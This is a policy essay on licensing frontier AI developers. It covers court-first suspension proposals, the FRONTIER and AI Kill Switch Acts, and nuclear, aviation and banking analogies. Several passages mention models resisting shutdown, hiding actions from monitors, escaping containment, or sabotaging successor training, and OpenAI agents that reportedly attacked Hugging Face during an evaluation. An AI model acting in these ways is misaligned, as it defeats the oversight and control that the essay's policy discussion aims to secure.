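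A company license that expires gives officials power over the company itself at each renewal. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a mayor decide which newspapers could put their vending boxes on city streets. The permits lasted a year, and the Court worried that a newspaper might soften its criticism of the mayor to get its next one. A developer that had to renew its license might avoid criticizing the president for the same reason. This risk is another reason to limit a fit-and-proper test to established facts.

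Approving individual models gives officials less power over the company as a whole than licensing the developer does, but it involves them more in judging the content of speech. An agency could reduce this problem by testing only for a short list of dangerous abilities and ignoring the rest of a model's output. It could also go to court promptly whenever it refused a release, which would meet most of the requirements in *Freedman*.

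Developers also have speech rights, whether or not their models do. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, it claimed that the designation violated the First Amendment, denied it due process, lacked statutory authority and was arbitrary, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. A developer could bring similar claims if it believed an agency had refused its license as punishment for criticism.

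Laws that make developers publish safety reports can also be challenged as compelled speech. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that a court might strike down the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties on this ground but keep the part that overrides state laws, leaving developers with neither federal nor state transparency rules. The risk is real because courts usually try to save the rest of a statute when one part fails. Congress could remove it by adding a sentence that voids the override if the transparency duties are struck down.

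### Making the government persuade a judge first

Under a conventional license, the agency acts first and the developer can then sue. Congress could instead require the government to convince a judge before stopping a model. Anthropic has proposed a version of this.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and meet a revenue or research-spending test. It focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. To prevent overreach, the framework suggests that an agency might have to sue for any remedy. In an emergency, the agency could act provisionally, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework presents these as options that Congress could combine.

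Politico reported on a draft bill on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge could order a suspension only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and above a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or badly hurt. Baker Botts explains that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

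The draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. That would rule out the shutdown power the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security. The draft also appears to leave out the framework's option of provisional action. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models*, which relays Politico's account, says that Commerce could not shut down a model by itself even if it found an imminent risk.

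The table compares this with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and a conventional license.

| Design | Before anyone objects | Who must prove the case | While the dispute continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional license | The model stays off the market | The developer, to the agency | It normally stays off |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | The developer may release the model | The commerce secretary, at a hearing if the developer asks for one | The secretary can suspend it for a limited time |
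| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | The developer may release the model | The Commerce Department, to a judge | It stays available unless the judge orders otherwise |

Licensing and Anthropic's draft differ most in how courts would treat uncertain evidence. Suppose government scientists think there is a 30 percent chance that Alder's new model could help someone cause an epidemic, while Alder's scientists put the chance near zero. A licensing agency could refuse to license the model, and under *Baltimore Gas* a court would probably accept the refusal if the agency explained it well. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to weigh the two estimates directly. A judge who found them equally believable would presumably rule for Alder, because the government would have the burden of proof.

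Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. These orders can last up to 14 days. But the government would need its evidence ready, and a judge without technical training might hesitate to shut down a product with millions of users based on a disputed test.

The court-first design answers the two main constitutional worries. It puts the burden on the government, as *Freedman* requires, and it gives the decision to someone the president cannot fire. It works best as an emergency power over models that are already in use. If it were the only control on dangerous models, it would allow every release that the government had not yet built a case against.

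Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its framework. A bill without the power to act provisionally seems to fall short of that standard.

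### The Senate talks

Senators have discussed a similar role for the courts. On September 11, 2026, Courtney Rozen reported for Reuters that Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They were also considering giving the government power to block unsafe models, with federal courts involved. Reuters relied on unnamed Senate aides and people close to the talks, and Stan notes that no bill text was public.

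CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a copy of the Reuters story, says that companies could challenge "that decision" in federal court. This suggests that courts would review the government's action only after it was taken, but the story doesn't settle whether the government would need a judge's order before acting. It also says that negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

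According to a second Reuters story a few days later, republished by Ya Libnan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. *Loper Bright* gives "reasonable" as an example of a word that can leave an agency some flexibility, so courts would probably allow the secretary some room for judgment if Congress asked the secretary to apply that standard. If the duty were enforceable only through lawsuits, judges or juries would decide what was reasonable case by case.

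Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, so John Thune and Ted Cruz, the two Republicans leading the talks, will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. President Trump has said that existing laws are adequate. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, which would require substantial Republican support.

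## Supervision, model changes and loss of the license

Alder, the fictional developer, would change its models many times before a court ruled on its license. It would spend much of the year waiting if every change needed permission, but if it could make any change freely, the license would soon describe a model that no longer existed. The law therefore has to define which changes Alder can make without permission, who checks its judgment about whether a change qualifies, and what happens when Alder gets it wrong.

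### The nuclear change rule

The owner of a nuclear plant writes a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures and shows how it would cope with particular accidents. Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner may later change the plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the license's technical specifications can stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. The owner needs a license amendment if the change would:

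- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident in the report
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from a method of analysis that the report relied on

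If none of these applies, the owner writes down why, keeps the record, and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Suppose the safety report assumes that a valve closes within ten seconds of a pipe break. The owner could probably install a valve that closes in nine seconds without asking. One that took fifteen might let more radiation escape, so it would probably need a license amendment. Engineers can work this out before installing the valve.

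In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed loosening the rule. Under its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, owners could use numerical estimates to show that an increase in risk was minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable program for checking those methods. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. An AI agency shouldn't copy the change on methods yet. Nuclear engineers have decades of data to check a new method against, while an AI developer that could choose its own tests might choose easier ones.

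### Four changes to an AI model

Alder's license could be based on a similar safety report that describes what the model can do, how Alder tested it, which tools it can use, who has access to it and what safeguards are in place. Alder would compare each later change with that report.

**More training.** Alder trains the model for two more weeks on computer code. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because nobody can calculate in advance what the training will do. It might make the model's code tidier, or raise its success rate at breaking into networks from 2 percent to 20. This part of the rule therefore can't work without evaluations. Alder would have to train the model in isolation and then repeat the tests in its safety report. It could release the update if the results stayed within the range that the agency had accepted, and would otherwise need approval.

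**New tools.** Alder lets the model run programs on outside servers. The weights are the same, but Alder needs approval because the model can now do things it could previously only describe, which makes a new type of accident possible. Alder would not need approval to add a calculator. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count some new features as a "substantial modification" if they called for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, but the developer would only have to publish a report by the time it released the change.

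**Wider access.** Alder opens the model to the public after a year with 200 vetted customers. The model's abilities haven't changed, but misuse is much more likely. If the safety report assumed vetted customers, Alder needs approval, and the agency would want to know how well the safeguards work against unvetted users. The original report would probably cover adding ten more vetted hospitals.

**Internal use to build a successor.** Alder lets the model design experiments, write training code and start training runs for the next model. Nothing leaves the company, so a rule limited to releases would not cover this change. The nuclear rule is better because it also covers tests and experiments that the safety report does not describe. A model that can start training runs could introduce a flaw into its successor or weaken its safeguards, which is a new type of accident.

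An inspector would find it difficult to tell when Alder had crossed that line, because its engineers might start by asking the model for suggestions and gradually stop checking them. The license should therefore name a specific step that an inspector could look for in the logs, such as letting the model start a large training run or change security settings without a person's approval. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but not to get permission for that use.

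### Approval in weeks

Copying the NRC's timetable would make the rule unworkable. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains that contested license amendments will generally follow a 12-month schedule under hearing rules that took effect in December 2026. If Alder updated its model every two weeks and one update in five needed approval, it would file about five applications a year. If each application took a year to decide, the first model would be obsolete before the agency ruled on it.

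The Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical software. Once it approves a manufacturer's plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Alder could similarly get advance approval for routine training, with a set of tests and a limit on each result. The licensing agency could then concentrate on changes outside the plan, which it might review in 30 days. It should also ask for a record of each change within days, since a summary every two years would describe models Alder had already retired.

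Advance approval gives Alder more room to misjudge a change, or to describe a large one as small. Someone outside Alder has to check.

### Resident inspectors

The NRC typically keeps two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and others visit during the year. NRC inspections took about 4,500 hours at one Maryland plant in 2018, according to the Calvert Recorder's *Fewer nuke plant inspections considered*. The NRC appoints the resident inspectors and pays them largely from fees that plant owners must pay whatever the inspectors find. Resident inspectors can enter the plant unannounced, on the same terms as its regular staff.

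An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had made "significant safety findings" that the plants had missed. But the system depends on political support. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) reports a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, though officials said it would not affect the resident inspectors. The agency has also lost staff, and one commissioner said those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

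An AI agency would need far fewer inspectors. Six at each of five developers would be 30 people. They would be hard to hire, because the developers want the same experts and can pay them much more.

### Private assessors and embedded evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors, which the largest developers would choose and pay. An assessor could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, and the assessor would have to disclose any serious limit on its access. The under secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

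The bill would also protect assessors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but a merely careless assessor would have little to fear except losing its government license.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Such evaluators could observe a model during training and see how staff used it, both of which an assessor who visits twice a year might miss. Because the promises are voluntary, each company can change the terms or end the arrangement. A license could require embedded evaluators, give them the right to report directly to the agency,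 and forbid the company to dismiss them without the agency's consent.

### Boeing's delegated employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has checked on the FAA's behalf that designs comply with federal rules. Boeing chose the unit's members when it was developing the 737 MAX.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers, then extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the extension. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived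 the FAA about the software.

A House committee's 2020 investigation found several cases in which Boeing employees doing work the FAA had delegated knew of a problem and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over who could do this work.

The extension of MCAS was the kind of change that Alder's rule is meant to catch. The system became more powerful after the first safety assessment, and people who needed to know were not told. Delegation alone did not cause the crashes, and an independent assessor would be under less pressure than a company's own employee. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, so government employees are not always independent either. But Boeing's experience is a good reason not to let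 a developer choose its only outside assessor.

| Checker | Who appoints | Who pays | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspector | The NRC | The NRC, largely from compulsory fees | Unannounced, on the same terms as plant staff |
| FRONTIER Act assessor | The developer, from licensed organizations | The developer | Records, staff and systems on request |
| Embedded evaluator, as pledged | No legal rule | No legal rule | Whatever the company allows |
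| Boeing's delegated employees, before the 2020 reforms | Boeing | Boeing | Access as employees |

A licensing agency could have a few government inspectors check logs, access lists and Alder's written reasons for not seeking approval, and have private assessors run the difficult tests. The agency would assign the assessors and pay them from license fees, so Alder could not reward a lenient one with more work.

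### From correction order to revocation

If revocation were the only penalty, the agency would probably ignore most breaches. The law should provide milder sanctions for ordinary ones.

| Sanction | A breach by Alder that might justify it |
|---|---|
| Correction order with a deadline | It reports a minor incident two days late |
| Fine | It misses the deadline to fix its monitoring |
| Stricter conditions, such as daily inspections | It repeatedly classifies large changes as small |
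| Ban on new releases or large training runs | An inspector finds unmonitored evaluations for the second time |
| Suspension of a model | The model can do something dangerous that its safeguards don't prevent |
| Revocation of the company license | Executives knowingly hide a theft of model weights |

The agency need not start at the top of the table when it responds to a breach. Alder might discover that a model was dangerous even though it had followed every rule. The agency should then suspend the model but not fine Alder, because a fine would discourage Alder from looking for other dangers. The agency would still have to follow the usual rules on notice before withdrawing Alder's license.

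Fines alone would not deter the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum is $1 million a day per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would cost it about 0.7 percent of each day's revenue.

### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act has no developer license to revoke, but if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order restrictions on its training and internal use as well as its release. The order could be narrow, for example blocking one group of users or allowing the model to run only with a certain safeguard. It would also cover modified versions and, normally, later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so Alder could not avoid the order by transferring the dangerous ability to a successor.

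Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. Alder would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, so Alder might wait up to 45 days for court review. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

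This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might still be able to act on other grounds, such as through an export order justified by the danger of foreign copying, like the one against Anthropic in June.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The secretary of homeland security would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or switching customers to an earlier version.

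The secretary could order any proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a model interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for ignoring a shutdown order at $20 million a day.

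The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to act before any harm occurs, if it can identify an imminent catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act would require an incident first, but the incident could be much smaller than a catastrophe. That act defines a covered company partly by the technology it offers to others, so a court might find that the law doesn't cover internal research models like those behind the Hugging Face attack. The government could not use either power to switch off stolen or published copies of a model.

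### Could the government revoke a major developer's license?

Revocation can destroy a company even if the decision later turns out to be a mistake. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its right to audit public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. Most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Its clients could at least move to four other large firms.

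A frontier developer might be harder to replace. Even the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and hospitals, banks and software companies that had built their systems around one model might need as long. After revocation, the developer would also still hold the model weights while losing its security staff. Both the agency and the developer would know this, so the developer might reasonably doubt a threat to revoke its license.

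The FAA has faced this problem with Boeing, the country's only maker of large passenger jets. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and later withdrew some of Boeing's power to certify finished aircraft. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, it capped production of the plane at 38 a month. These measures cost Boeing a great deal, but it kept its production certificate throughout and stayed in business.

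An AI agency could use similar partial sanctions. It could suspend one model and leave an older one running, as effectively happened at Anthropic under the export order. It could also remove an executive, require the company to hand a service to a licensed rival, or ban new training runs while existing customers kept their access. A training ban is probably the most credible threat to a company that many others depend on, because it would hurt investors, who are paying for the next model, much more than hospitals using the current one. But it would do nothing about a danger in the model already running.

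Congress could make stronger sanctions more credible by reducing that dependence beforehand. Large banks must already give regulators plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A license could require Alder to plan how it would move essential customers to another model and who would guard the weights if it closed. The agency could also make Alder rehearse the switch each year with a few customers. The agency could suspend the main model without shutting down a hospital's systems if the rehearsal took two days, but revocation would not yet be a realistic threat if it took six months.

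## Entry barriers, capture and open-weight developers

An agency's threat to revoke a license would be more credible if customers had many other developers to turn to. But licensing might reduce the number of developers, by adding costs that new companies cannot afford or by giving established ones influence over the rules. It could also shut out developers who publish their model weights.

### A fixed cost and a small company

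Suppose meeting the license conditions costs every developer $50 million a year for security staff, outside assessors and paperwork. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.1 percent for one with $50 billion. If both had a profit margin of 20 percent before this expense, the smaller company would lose half its profit and the larger one 0.5 percent.

A start-up with no revenue would have to use its investors' money to pay both the compliance bill and its expenses while it waits for a license. If it spends $40 million a month on staff and computers, a six-month review costs it $240 million, almost five times the compliance bill. An established developer can keep selling its current model while it waits.

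Guha and colleagues expect licensing to favor established companies, and warn that very heavy requirements could amount to a partial ban. As an example, they cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure includes research that companies would have done anyway, so it overstates the cost of regulation.

Training a frontier model is already so expensive that compliance costs might not change who can afford it. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI, $50 million in compliance costs would add 5 percent to that spending. Compliance could cost much more if the license also required $2 billion of insurance.

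### Staying below the line

Congress could exempt small companies by requiring a license only above a certain revenue, say $500 million. A company just below that threshold would then have a reason to stay there. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, its revenue would have to reach $750 million before the added profit covered the $50 million cost of licensing.

Some banks have kept their assets just below the thresholds at which stricter rules apply. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 originally required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run annual stress tests and have a risk committee with independent directors, and it imposed more duties at $50 billion (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023). In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao used this bunching to estimate what the rules cost, since the growth a bank gives up to avoid a rule shows roughly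 how expensive it expects the rule to be. The estimated costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. An AI agency should therefore be cautious about developers' claims of what a license would cost them.

In France, many labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. An earlier version of the study, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen's *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that small firms gained the most and workers lost the most. A threshold can therefore protect small companies while harming the wider economy.

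This problem is probably smaller for frontier AI, because a company that expects to double its revenue in a year would soon pass $750 million. Congress could also phase in the duties between, say, $500 million and $1 billion of revenue, so that they would not all apply at once.

### New banks after the financial crisis

Banking offers some evidence of what happens to new companies when licensing rules tighten. From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 banks opened each year in the United States. From 2010 to 2015, four opened in total. Dodd-Frank had just added many rules, and in 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had extended from three years to seven the period in which a new bank must follow its approved business plan.

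*Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, examined whether regulation was to blame for the shortage of new banks. It used data on US counties from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how interest rates, population, income and other local conditions affected the number of new banks. It also included a variable for any general change from 2010 onward, which would capture the effect of the new regulation.

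For 2006, before the crisis, one of their two main models predicted 136 new banks, close to the actual figure of 145. The economists then changed one thing at a time:

- With the weak economy and low interest rates of 2013, but without the post-2010 change, the model predicted 34 new banks, a fall of 75 percent.
- With the healthy economy of 2006, but with the post-2010 change, it predicted 9, a fall of 94 percent.

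The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause could have put off the same founder. The second also includes any effect of near-zero interest rates and greater fear of risk, which arrived at about the same time as the new rules and which the model cannot separate from them. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused between 0 and 93 percent of the fall. They also found that existing banks expanded into fewer new areas, which the rules for new banks cannot explain.

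The study therefore shows that most of the decline would have happened without new regulation, but it does not show that the regulation was harmless. If few new AI developers appeared after Congress passed a licensing law, researchers would likewise have to separate the effect of the license from the effects of changes in chip prices and in investors' willingness to fund new laboratories.

A difficult application can lead a company to stay in business but avoid the license. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025) argues that having to satisfy several agencies deters people from founding banks, while many financial technology companies work mostly outside the bank regulators' direct supervision. An AI start-up might similarly avoid a license by moving abroad.

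### How companies could capture the agency

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery.

Established companies may help write the licensing standards. In the 2023 Senate hearing that Hendrix transcribed, Altman said OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it. A rule requiring six months of testing would have changed little for OpenAI but might have ruined a start-up. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. This is a correlation, and states where physicians lobby most may differ in other ways that affect licensing.

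Staff may also move between the agency and the industry. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to anger it. An agency employee who has just left a developer may regard its methods as normal and see no need for stricter ones.

Finally, an agency may depend on companies for its knowledge. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that officials who lack a deep understanding of AI "have little choice but to defer to industry". This can happen even if every official is honest. Even METR, whose staff are specialists, relied partly on scores from OpenAI when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol.

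A company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that industry standards may lead companies to release models more responsibly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed laws that would not require developers to hold a license. That is hard to explain if they mainly wanted licensing to keep out rivals, although they may have decided that a powerful agency would hurt them more than competition would.

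### Howard's argument for openness

In an essay responding to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, reasons that, as with a computer, nobody can guarantee that people will never misuse a general-purpose model. The only way to make it safe is therefore to keep the full model private and let the public use a restricted service. But if AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, the few people with the full model will have enormous power over everyone else. Others will try to get the model by theft or bribery, or by taking over the companies and the licensing board.

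Howard would instead regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive infrastructure, such as machines that print DNA. He would also support open models, so that many more experts could look for threats and build defenses.

Concentrated power is a serious worry, and a license that drove out competitors would concentrate it further. But the cost of training already limits how many companies can build frontier models. Without licensing, the leaders of those companies would still control the full models, and fewer outsiders would be watching them.

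Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them. That claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Howard could reply that an evaluation is a kind of use, but a law regulating use would then have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, as a company license would.

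### Reducing the barriers and the influence

Exempting small companies is the simplest way to help new entrants, but it can leave dangerous models unregulated. Guha and colleagues note that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can build an important model before it has many customers. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting small developers from the expensive duties while still requiring them to report dangerous capabilities and serious incidents.

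Conflict-of-interest rules could limit the movement of staff between the agency and developers. Federal law already bars many senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI inspectors would make them less dependent on a developer's goodwill, but might discourage some experts from joining the agency. Guha and colleagues suggest paying private auditors from a common pool, restricting the other services they can sell to the companies they audit, and creating a body to oversee them. To limit companies' influence over standards, the agency could publish its drafts and all comments on them, which the White House did not do with its August 2026 framework.

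Public money could help lower entry barriers and limit capture. The agency could test a small applicant's model for free and lend it secure computers, much as the Food and Drug Administration can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. It could also hire enough experts to check developers' claims. Congress should provide part of the agency's budget, because an agency that depended entirely on fees from five large developers might hesitate to take action that would put one of them out of business.

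Even so, licensing would favor large companies over small ones. A start-up would have to pay its staff while it waited for a decision, even if testing were free. A short deadline for that decision might therefore help it more than a grant.

### When the weights are public

Open-weight developers face a different problem, which money cannot solve. Once a developer publishes its model's weights, it has no more control over the model than if the weights had been stolen, so it can no longer carry out most of a license holder's continuing duties.

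Suppose a nonprofit called Birch publishes the weights of a new model on Monday. By Thursday people have downloaded 20,000 copies, and a researcher finds that a few thousand dollars of further training makes the model helpful to someone designing a dangerous virus. The licensing agency can order Birch to remove the files from its website, but it can't recall the copies. Birch doesn't know who has them or what those people are doing with them. Birch can release a safer version, but people can keep the old one.

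The agency could not easily transfer the duties to the people with copies, because many would be individuals or foreign companies that the agency might be unable to find. Birch could still report problems it learned about, but that is a much weaker protection than being able to switch the model off.

Howard accepts that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, because anyone can retrain it. But he argues, as do Guha and colleagues, that openness also has safety benefits. Guha and colleagues cite OSS-Fuzz, which continuously scans open-source software and has found more than 30,000 problems. Outside researchers can also study an open model without the developer's permission.

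The comparison with open-source software only partly supports open weights. Maintainers can fix a flaw that researchers find in an open-source program, and honest users want the fix. But if researchers find that a published model can help make a weapon, the people who want that ability will ignore the update.

### Exemption, approval or a ban

A licensing law could treat publication in three main ways.

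| Rule | What Birch may do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Publish without a license | Protects open research and small developers | Nobody has to review a dangerous model before it is public |
| Approval before release | Publish if the agency agrees | Allows harmless models to be published | A mistaken approval is permanent |
| Ban above a set capability | Publish only if the model is below the limit | Gives officials less discretion | The limit goes out of date, and the strongest models stay with a few companies |

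Fully exempting open-weight developers from licensing would be hard to justify for the most capable models, because a developer would have fewer duties for a release that nobody can reverse than for one it can switch off. The exemption might also encourage a company to publish a model to avoid the cost of supervising it. A narrower exemption, like the one in the European Union's AI law, makes more sense. Howard warned in 2023 that the law might effectively ban open models, but the final version exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

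If an open-weight model needed approval before release, the agency would have to test both the model the developer plans to publish and the versions misusers could make from it. Its testers would remove the safeguards and train the model further on dangerous material. They could still miss something, so the agency could also require a trial period in which outside researchers used the model on the developer's computers. If the researchers found a serious danger, the developer could still withdraw the model because its weights would not yet be public. The trial would delay publication by some months, and a small nonprofit might need public money to pay for the computers.

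A ban on publishing models above a set capability would give Birch more certainty, but somebody would still have to measure the capability, and the right limit would change over time. If a foreign developer had already published an equally capable model, stopping Birch would do little to prevent misuse and would deprive American researchers of a model they could study. Better defenses, such as stricter checks by companies that make DNA to order, could also make a once-dangerous model safe to publish.

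The best rule is probably to exempt models well below the frontier and require approval for the rest. Congress could add a ban for one or two abilities, such as giving an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, and have the agency review the ban every year. Requiring approval would give officials a good deal of power over who may publish, so safeguards against capture would matter more here than for other parts of the license. A large developer that sells access to a closed model would gain if the agency refused permission to a free competitor, and could present its objection as a safety concern.

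## Whether a license can be granted without evaluation results

Cedar is a fictional start-up that wants to train its first frontier model, and Congress requires a company license before training begins. Cedar's application contains:

- a report from a hired team that spent six weeks trying to steal a dummy file the size of Cedar's future weights, and failed
- background checks on its executives, which found nothing of concern, and a written list of each one's duties
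- a $2 billion insurance policy
- a plan for testing the model, but no test results

Cedar has no evaluation results because it has no model, and every new developer would be in the same position under such a law. An established developer with several models and no results would be different, because the agency could reasonably ask why its managers had never evaluated them.

### Cedar's file in the four places

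If the law covers companies that plan to spend over $1 billion on AI research this year, Cedar's budget is enough to determine whether it needs a license. A compute threshold works about as well, because Cedar knows how large a training run it has planned. Evaluations would matter for this decision only if Congress also wanted to cover dangerous models from companies below the threshold.

The agency can give Cedar the same duties as every other license holder without testing anything. If the law instead requires stricter protection for more dangerous models, the agency has to know how dangerous Cedar's model will be. It could forecast this from tests of other developers' models, but Cedar can't supply any results of its own.

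**Proof that the conditions are met.** An inspector can call the insurer, interview the executives and repeat the attempted theft. Containment is harder to verify. The inspector can confirm that the monitors work and that the network has no outside connection, but whether the isolation will hold depends partly on how good the model is at breaking out.

The agency can use records alone to revoke Cedar's license for hiding a break-in or letting its insurance lapse. To revoke the license because Cedar's model can attack hospitals, someone has to show that the model has that ability.

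The table applies the same questions to each criterion. "Necessary" means the agency could not sensibly decide without evaluation results from this model or similar ones. "Useful" means results would improve the decision, and "unnecessary" means records, interviews and inspections are enough. The last row shows how different model approval is, though it is not a criterion for a company license.

| Criterion | Who must meet it | How strict it should be | Proof that it is met | Withdrawal |
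|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights | Unnecessary | Useful for a common minimum; necessary to fit the level to the model | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Containment | Unnecessary | Necessary, short of complete isolation | Unnecessary for the monitors; necessary for the strength of the isolation | Useful |
| Fitness and governance | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary for records and duties; necessary to judge a decision to release | Unnecessary for dishonesty |
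| Insurance | Unnecessary | Unnecessary for a flat sum; necessary for a sum based on risk | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| A testing program | Unnecessary | Useful | Unnecessary to show that tests took place; useful to show that they were good | Unnecessary if the company skipped them |
| Safety of a particular model | Useful | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |

Cedar can meet the testing criterion with a credible plan for tests it will run later.

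### Nuclear plants: the applicant and the reactor

An application for a nuclear license covers both the company and its product. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications*, an applicant must give the facts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needs to assess the applicant's technical and financial qualifications, character and citizenship. An applicant that wants to run a reactor must also describe the plant's technical specifications, which become part of the license.

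The NRC then makes a separate finding on each matter. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of operating license*, it must find, among other things, that:

- there is reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public
- the applicant is technically and financially qualified
- the applicant has met the rules on insurance for accidents
- the license would not harm national security or public health and safety

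An applicant can't make up for failing one finding by doing well on another. The NRC's *Common standards* exempts an electric utility from the financial test when it applies for an operating license, but the utility must still show that the plant is safe. If an AI agency copied this system in full, it would have to refuse Cedar a license to deploy a model, however good the company was.

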